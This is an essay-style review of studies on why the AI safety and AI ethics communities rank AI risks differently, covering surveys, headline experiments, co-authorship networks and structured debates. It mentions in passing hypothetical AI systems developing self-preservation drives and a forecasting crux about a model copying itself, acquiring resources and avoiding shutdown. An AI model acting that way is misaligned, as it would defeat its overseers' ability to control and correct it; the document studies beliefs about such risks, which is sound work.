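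The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a badly behaved system. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to think that sufficiently advanced systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

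These are clusters of beliefs, not necessarily two camps of people. Field linked statements whose correlation was at least 0.25, a threshold low enough that many respondents could hold mixed views. 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable for someone who thinks the danger is real but smaller than headlines suggest.

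Field found that the least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. One such concept was instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself. In the detailed results, 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. In the abstract, however, Field writes that only 21% had heard of it.

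Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, in which case learning about it should make people more worried. To test this, Field gave each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, one of them a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that didn't cover the subject. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The test was weak because only 87 people continued to the final part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, and the readings took less than five minutes, so they may not have the effect that months of study can.

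Worry could also lead people to learn about AI safety. A researcher frightened by a new model may read Bostrom and then recognise "instrumental convergence" in a survey. Field surveyed people at only one point in time, so the correlation fits this explanation just as well.

If either explanation had a strong effect, we would expect researchers who had thought hard about advanced AI to be much more worried than those who had not. AI Impacts found only that they gave "similar and somewhat higher" probabilities. Thinking about the subject is not the same as reading AI safety research, since a determined sceptic may also think about it a great deal. But the small difference suggests that neither persuasion by that research nor worried people's tendency to read it has a very strong effect among AI researchers in general.

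The AI safety community may teach its members its vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, so one would expect them to know the terms. Field's published percentages and averages are consistent with only seven or eight safety researchers, but even a group that small could produce much of the correlation.

Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a five-point scale, average agreement with that belief was 1.57 among safety researchers and 3.27 among academics. Suppose that seven safety researchers also scored 2.5 points higher than everyone else on familiarity, and that the standard deviation of familiarity, a measure of how widely scores varied, was 1.4. The correlation for the whole sample would then be about −0.2 even if familiarity and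 the belief were unrelated among everyone else.

Another result suggests that Field was partly measuring vocabulary. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation, which is close to the main idea of instrumental convergence. Only 37% knew even a little about that term, so some respondents must have reached the belief without knowing the term well.

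Community teaching seems the best explanation of Field's correlation, although the sample is too small to rule out the others. If Field had asked about "recourse", a term from AI ethics, people who knew it would probably have been more worried about automated decisions. An AI ethics researcher could then say that people are indifferent to bias because they don't know the literature, but that correlation would have the same three possible explanations.

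### The missing comparison

None of these surveys compares the two communities. AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals, but not from the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. Field counted safety researchers separately but had no AI ethics group. The UCL sample included social scientists who study AI, but the analysis did not separate respondents by community. Most respondents in all three samples probably belong to neither community. Their answers are good evidence against the claim that AI researchers as a whole share one community's priorities, but much weaker evidence about why the communities disagree.

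Opinion may also have changed since 2024. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The statement is a petition, so it doesn't show how common its signatories' views are, and support for slower development doesn't show how a person ranks the risks.

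Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey that asked existential-risk researchers in the AI safety community which routes to catastrophe concerned them most. One route was the intelligence explosion that Bostrom wrote about. Individual estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

An estimate of 0.1% is one-fiftieth of the median in the AI Impacts surveys, so a person can work on existential risk while thinking it much less likely than a typical AI researcher does. Since that person doesn't have an unusually high estimate of the danger, they must put catastrophe first for another reason, such as its severity, concern for future generations or the neglect of the problem.

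## Experiments on whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

Some people in AI safety work on catastrophe because they think others neglect it. Critics in AI ethics argue that warnings of extinction lead people to neglect present harms. This is partly a psychological claim that researchers can test. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. It is much less clear whether such warnings affect laws, news coverage or research funding.

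### One argument, three claims

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument from articles in the popular media. In their version, talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. They conclude that these claims are largely unsupported. One of the seven co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the paper's reasons for themselves.

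This version of the argument is easier to attack than it needs to be, because it depends heavily on how executives and politicians behave. A stronger version starts from the fact that people, newspapers, parliaments and foundations can deal with only a few problems at a time. Extinction is dramatic, so it takes up some of that capacity. Editors and funders also tend to treat AI as a single topic, so some of the attention and money that extinction gains would otherwise have gone to AI's present harms. This could happen without anyone intending it, and even if the danger of extinction were real.

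The stronger version still combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

| What extinction warnings reduce | Evidence that would test the claim |
|---|---|
| Public concern about present harms | Experiments that show the warnings to some people and not to others |
| Media and policy attention to present harms | Records of coverage, hearings and laws, with an estimate of what they would have covered otherwise |
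| Money and talent for work on present harms | Records of grants and careers, with an estimate of what funders and researchers would have chosen otherwise |

Even with proof that attention had moved, people could still disagree about whether the move was bad. Maya, who put welfare software first in the earlier example, would call it a distraction, while Tom, who put catastrophe first, would call it a correction.

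### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction reduce public concern about present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. Participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

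In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

Participants in the third experiment rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, but gave the two similar ratings for impact. Hoes and Gilardi describe this as greater concern about immediate harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about their paper, objects that the ratings show only that people think existential risks are less likely. The objection is fair, because none of the three ratings measures which problem people think should come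 first.

The extinction headlines had these effects:

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
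| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce three or four false positives on average even if none of the effects were real, and the adjusted figures allow for this.

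The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven results for immediate risks went up and one went down, but only one of the increases was statistically clear. This is weak evidence that fear of extinction adds to other worries about AI.

The single decrease is the best evidence for the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the decrease. However, it had no British participants, and it asked people to rate every statement, whereas the second experiment gave each person one at random. Either difference might explain why the effect disappeared, though chance is the simpler explanation.

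### How much distraction could the experiments have missed?

Failing to find an effect does not rule out a small one. In the third experiment, the headlines could have lowered concern by up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but probably not by much more. This estimate comes from a calculation using the published p-values.

However, the headlines raised fear of extinction only a little, so there was little new fear to displace concern about present harms. Participants also saw the headlines and answered the questions in the same survey. Years of news about extinction might have a larger effect than five headlines, or people might get used to it.

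People can also raise one rating without lowering another, but their attention is limited. Suppose Nadia rates her concern about misinformation at 8 out of 10 and about extinction at 3. After reading the headlines, she still gives misinformation 8 but raises extinction to 9. Her ratings show no distraction, but if she has time to write only one letter to her representative, it may now be about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks and to sign a petition, but their published test of the distraction argument uses the ratings.

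The results fit less well with the simple prediction that people put the most dreaded hazard first. Extinction has nearly every quality in the dread factor, but participants rated it less likely than bias or job losses, and the headlines did not remove the gap. Since Hoes and Gilardi did not measure dread, a defender of the prediction could say that a headline is too brief to make anyone picture the end of humanity.

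### What the public puts first

Travis M.'s *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 study in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI. About half saw only a one-sentence definition of each problem. The rest also read a longer account with examples, and the one on superintelligence concluded with the possible extinction of all life on earth. The longer accounts raised average concern across the 16 problems by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, too little to distinguish from chance.

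Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control, job losses and concentration of power. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, but handing more and more control to AI, which is also an AI safety concern, ranked seventh. Bias and discrimination ranked tenth and inequality eleventh, so the list supports the AI ethics community's priorities little more than the AI safety community's. Many of the differences in the middle of the list were too small to be reliable. Only AI suffering, in last place, averaged below "somewhat concerned".

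People who worried more about one problem tended to worry more about the others. All the correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.48. If fears about AI reinforce each other, we would expect this pattern, but a general tendency to worry would also produce it.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 risks. Both groups thought existential risks were much less likely than the others but considerably more damaging. Overall, voters rated AI's risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did. The researchers emailed 8,000 people to get the 120 experts, so the expert figures need some caution.

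Multiplying the two ratings doesn't show which risk matters most, because the impact scale stops at 10. Suppose a voter rates misinformation 9 out of 10 for likelihood and 8 for impact, and extinction 3 for likelihood and 10 for impact. The products are 72 for misinformation and 30 for extinction. But if the voter believes extinction would be a thousand times worse than misinformation, the scale has no way to record that. Extinction would need an impact score of 8,000, which would raise its product to 24,000.

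When people can answer in their own words, they mention more familiar problems than extinction. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, voters wrote mostly about the economy, then misinformation, then the loss of human skills. But when Quinnipiac University Poll raised the subject of extinction in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

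In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two political issues. "Don't care" is probably too strong, since these voters may think that politicians can do nothing about the risk.

### An hour at Harvard

People do seem to change their minds when they are exposed to much more than five headlines. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him. Their joint paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reports that 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered the same questions before and after the event. Their mean estimate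 of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The starting figure was already 34 percentage points above the mean for AI researchers in 2023, a gap more than five times as large as the effect of the event. Before Soares spoke, 93% of these people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The time between the surveys may explain some of this, but people who go to a talk with that title are hardly representative of the public.

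Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. There was no control group, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. The survey also didn't ask about present harms, so it can't show whether the newcomers became less worried about them.

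### Do extinction warnings mobilise people?

If warnings of extinction fail to hold the public's attention, they can't take much of it away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that these warnings do fail. They want public pressure for AI regulation, partly to prevent a catastrophe, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. They give three psychological reasons why the warnings fail: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

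A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, covering jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last.

The themes did not rank neatly by whether the harm was present or future. Inequality, a central concern of AI ethics, was also among the less persuasive themes, while weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Choosing a message in a survey is much easier than signing a petition or going to a meeting. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that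 their psychological explanations apply to AI.

They also suggest, though they did not test it, that people in AI safety are unusual in being able to hear about mortal danger and act on it. If so, the community may have recruited people who react differently from most people, which would help explain why its priorities are so unlike the public's.

Their November 2025 claim that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk is already out of date. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals who worry about this has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has stayed almost level, at 44%. Who delivers the warnings may help explain the difference. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing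 to liberals but not to conservatives. Respondents supported the six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

Worry about jobs has grown too. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. Crowding out would produce the opposite trend, but this is weak evidence against it because more capable AI could have increased both fears.

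### Laws and grants

Surveys of ordinary people can't test the rest of the distraction argument, because a minister with time for only one AI bill may listen to a few advisers and ignore public opinion.

Swoboda and colleagues look at what politicians did. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs, although extinction had been in the news for months. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit did concentrate on existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that even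 in Britain, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

These examples refute the claim that politicians stopped caring about present harms, but not the more modest claim that they would have done more without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might be a priority for reducing present harms but useless against extinction risk.

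*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype, as saying that he was wrong about the distraction argument and had decided so more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi's paper. He distinguishes the feared effect on individual opinion from the feared effect on the coalitions that lobby for policies, and thinks neither has occurred. His view carries some weight because he is conceding a point to the other side, but it is a judgement about a few political episodes, not a measurement.

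The evidence on funding is older and more limited. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, published soon after extinction became a major news story. Grunewald found that Google searches related to AI ethics had grown or held steady, and that organisations in the field were still receiving grants. For instance, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on this one before the news coverage. The larger grant also doesn't rule out distraction, since Ford might have given even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

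A better test would track funders that support both kinds of work. If their spending on AI ethics grew more slowly after 2023 than that of similar funders with no interest in existential risk, this would suggest that funding for existential risk was displacing funding for ethics. The same records could test the reverse complaint, made by a commenter on the blog post, that people who see present harms as the real problem draw money and talent away from preventing catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's paper doesn't support that complaint either, because it reports the effects of extinction headlines, not of headlines about immediate harms.

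## Records of collaboration and argument between the two sides

Most surveys and experiments on fear of AI have sampled people outside both communities, but researchers also leave records in the papers they write together and the arguments they make in public. Co-authorship records show that people who study safety and people who study ethics mostly work apart, though the headline figure probably exaggerates the separation. The public arguments about existential risk are mainly about how AI will develop and behave, and less about values. But nearly all of them are between people who fear advanced AI and people who don't, which is a different dispute from the one between AI safety and AI ethics.

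### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship in the two fields. They searched 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences, including FAccT, AIES and the largest machine-learning meetings. They looked for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 papers left, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% matched only ethics keywords and 9.5% matched both.

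Roytburg and Miller then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, excluding people with only one paper in the collection. They found that 83.1% of these collaborations were between people on the same side. If authors had chosen partners without regard to side, the figure would have been about half, calculated from the published percentages.

They also counted the steps between authors. Two co-authors are one step apart, and a researcher is two steps from a co-author's other co-authors. The table gives the share of pairs within reach of each other:

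| Number of steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 or fewer | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 or fewer | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of mixed pairs, meaning one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, were within five steps of each other in the network. When they shuffled only the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure rose to 21.5%, a real but not large gap. Within five steps, ethics researchers were more likely to reach a safety researcher than another ethics researcher. By seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for same-side pairs was too small to distinguish from chance.

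The 83.1% figure needs more caution. Roytburg and Miller describe it as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, but they classified 51% of the authors with at least two papers as having a mixed record. Someone who had written only pure safety papers also couldn't share a paper with someone who had written only pure ethics papers, because the joint paper would have to be purely about safety and purely about ethics. The links between the two sides must therefore involve people with mixed records, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to the side that most of their work belonged to.

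Co-authors also tend to get the same label because they share papers. Suppose Ana and Ben care equally about fairness and robustness, and their employer asks them to write two papers together on robustness. If they publish nothing else, both are labeled safety researchers, and their partnership counts as a link within safety, even though neither chose the other for having the same priorities. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it separates the labels from the papers that produced them.

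The labels describe subjects, which are only a rough guide to how someone ranks risks. The safety keywords include "existential risk", but also "interpretability", "jailbreaking" and "distributional shift", which occurs when inputs differ from a model's training data. An engineer who makes image classifiers more reliable in fog could count as a safety researcher even if she thinks worrying about extinction is silly. The ethics keywords are equally broad and include copyright and deepfakes.

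Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few "critical brokers". The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two sides, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of this concentration would exist without any divide, because a few prolific authors connect many people in this network. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of routes through the top 1% fell to zero. They take this as a sign of fragility, but the share also fell to zero in the randomised networks.

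Comparing two other specialities, such as robotics and speech recognition, would help explain the 83.1%. If their researchers were just as separate, ordinary specialisation would be enough to account for the figure, without a quarrel. But the study left out preprints and blog posts, where much AI safety work appears. People who publish only there may have even less contact with AI ethics than the researchers in the study.

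### Recruitment, money and training

Co-authorship can't show how researchers came to hold their priorities. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how the AI safety community attracts and trains its members. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning one that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine how it builds community through online forums and career advice, forecasts AI's progress, does research, and runs prize competitions.

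They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student, interested in the ethics of technology, who gets her friends, reading and choice of career from one community. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on online forums about how to do the most good, and decides to work on AI risk. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends her spare time reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

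The community has also been well funded. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed large sums to effective altruism and related causes through a fund attached to his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong". Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on AI safety, tropical diseases and cultured meat. They argue that claims to technical expertise are central to how the movement decides what is worth funding and defends those decisions.

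All this is consistent with two explanations of why members put catastrophe first. The community may select people who already do, or it may influence people who previously did not. Suppose 50 of a university's 1,000 computer science students think AI catastrophe is the most important risk, and a safety group opens with 40 members. If all 40 come from those 50, the group is unanimous from the start. If the 40 are typical students, only two will hold that view when they join, but the group might persuade the other 38 within a year. A survey of the members at the end of the year would produce the same result in both cases.

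A survey of the whole university would distinguish selection from influence. Under pure selection, 50 students would still put catastrophe first, while under pure influence 88 would. Researchers could compare universities where a group has recently opened with similar universities that don't have one. They would then have to ask whether the 38 additional students had responded to arguments or to the wish to fit in, since both are forms of influence.

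Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left AI ethics out of their analysis, so their study can't show that AI safety shapes its members more than AI ethics does. A doctoral student whose supervisor, department and conferences all focus on discrimination is in much the same position as the student in their example. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* identifies one difference: people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. This freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. It may also have made them less likely to meet critics at work, though universities have orthodoxies too.

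### Where arguments about existential risk part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for these disagreements in episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is an American interview series in which guests often talk for two or three hours.

Two language models independently summarised what each guest said about AI's risks, then broke it down into conclusions and their premises. A third model compared the results and produced a final version. The models sorted the premises into claims about current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, value judgements and definitions. They also added premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest hadn't stated.

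For existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest, which made 9,182 pairs. They kept the pairs with incompatible conclusions and looked for the points where the two arguments contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a "root" if it did not depend on any other.

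One pair is the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so engineers can add safeguards as they go, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven contradictions between them, four of which would disappear if the two men agreed on whether progress will be gradual and manageable. The other two underlying disagreements were whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether past success in countering dangerous technologies is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance.

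These were the averages for all the pairs with at least one contradiction:

| Kind of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. The first column matters because people can contradict each other only about things they discuss. Guests relied on current facts more than on any other kind of premise, but current facts produced only half as many root disagreements as their share of the premises would suggest. Forecasts produced more than twice as many as their share would suggest.

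Disputes about jobs were similar, with forecasts accounting for 47.8% of the roots. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, accounting for about a third of the contradictions, but the sample was too small to show that they were over-represented. For example, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest chatbot entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda's claim that AI companions reduce loneliness, but thought human company was better regardless.

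### Why the podcast results don't settle the dispute over rankings

Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists, so the AI ethics community is thinly represented. Many of its members would presumably count as optimists about existential risk because they consider it negligible, but they have little else in common with LeCun, who expects AI to become safer as it improves. Averaging the optimists' views therefore doesn't help much in explaining why Gebru and Bostrom disagree.

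The method also leaves out much of the dispute about priorities. Koçak and colleagues excluded pairs that differed only in emphasis, since one person could hold both conclusions. But people can agree that "biased software needs urgent attention" and that "advanced AI could kill everyone" and still disagree about which problem should get the next grant.

In one of their own examples, Andrew Ng said that talk of aligning advanced AI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses, while the economist Paul Krugman said that current automation is no different in kind from earlier shifts. The models classified these conclusions as incompatible but identified no premises that contradicted each other. Krugman was talking about automation's effect on jobs, and Ng was talking about which problems deserve attention. A method designed to find incompatible claims about the same thing will often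 miss the distraction argument.

For the same reason, the low figure for values may not apply to the two communities. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be terrible, but their agreement doesn't show how much weight either gives to future generations or to people who are already disadvantaged. As the example of Maya and Tom showed, differences in these weights can reverse a ranking even when people agree on every fact.

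Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, which is good evidence that the models extracted the guests' arguments accurately. The students did not check how the models classified the disagreements, and some of those classifications are debatable. For instance, the models classified the question of whether past countermeasures are a guide to unrecoverable disasters as one of current fact, but it is at least as much about what counts as good evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has no separate category for such disagreements.

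The podcast study also argues that cultural priors and moral values would not have predicted its results. Kahan's version of cultural theory arguably would have, since it holds that people's values affect which claims about danger they accept. Two people could disagree only about forecasts and causes, yet do so because they want different kinds of society. The study shows what people disagree about, but not why they came to disagree.

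### Eight weeks of structured debate

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 22 people. Eleven were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of these were "superforecasters", generalists with exceptional forecasting records, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI, recruited through the effective altruism movement and the project's funder, Open Philanthropy.

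Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. These were their median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
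| Chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The debate narrowed the gap very little, and even that change may have had other causes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining disagreement very well.

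This stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said their beliefs had changed, while 24% said they had not and about 41% said it was complicated.

The disagreement depended heavily on the question, as the last row of the table shows. For the forecasts to 2100, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years, and the sceptics' estimate was less than a hundredth of the concerned group's. The 1,000-year question also covered lesser disasters, such as the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. On that question, the sceptics' estimate was three-quarters of the concerned group's.

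Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a useful crux with a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She sees a 20% chance that the answer to a question will be reassuring, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Otherwise, her estimate would rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates must average to her current one: (0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%) = 25%.

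One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if it happened, and concerned participants would worry less if it didn't. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a typical pair's gap only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

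The groups disagreed mostly about the longer term. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. As in the podcast study, these disagreements are about forecasts and causes.

The participants also started from different assumptions. Sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group gave more weight to such reasoning and to the fact that humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. The sceptics' demand for real-world demonstrations resembles the AI ethics community's preference for documented harms, but the similarity is in standards of evidence, not priorities. The project did not ask anyone to weigh extinction against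 discrimination or surveillance.

Some sceptics found their own low estimates alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. So people whose probability estimates differ greatly may still rank the risk the same. Critics in AI ethics who rank extinction low can't assume that sceptical forecasters agree with them.

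For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, though participants may simply defer to their peers. Either way, this helps explain why eight weeks of discussion with the other side had so little effect. People who change their minds mainly when trusted colleagues do will probably not be persuaded by strangers, even if the arguments are good.

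### One intelligence or many?

Some of these forecasts may rest on different ideas of what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes two. "Realists" believe that intelligence is a single general capacity, which animals, people and machines have to different degrees. "Pluralists" believe that it consists of many abilities, each suited to a particular environment, and that no common scale can rank them.

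Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well in a featureless desert but would fail in a forest, where an animal needs landmarks. A realist sees two imperfect solutions to one general problem, navigation. A pluralist replies that the ant and the forest animal face different problems, which only an outside observer would group together.

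The same split affects how researchers interpret AI's progress. As models grow, they improve at many tasks. Realists see this as movement towards general intelligence, while pluralists see systems getting better at the tests people have chosen. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Oldenburg and colleagues count among the pluralists, quotes an engineer who compared such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

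If intelligence is one quantity, as realists hold, machines could eventually have more of it than people, and a superintelligence with bad goals becomes the obvious danger. If there is no such quantity, as pluralists hold, it makes more sense to examine what particular systems do in courts, workplaces and the news. Realists tend to favour rules based on how capable a model is, and pluralists rules based on how people use it. Field's clusters of "uncontrollable agent" and "controllable tool" beliefs divide in roughly the same way.

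This explanation is promising because it accounts for both communities' priorities and for how they can draw opposite conclusions from the same results. But it is a conceptual argument, supported by examples from the literature. Oldenburg and colleagues did not survey researchers to check whether realists put catastrophe first, and they accept that many people hold intermediate views.

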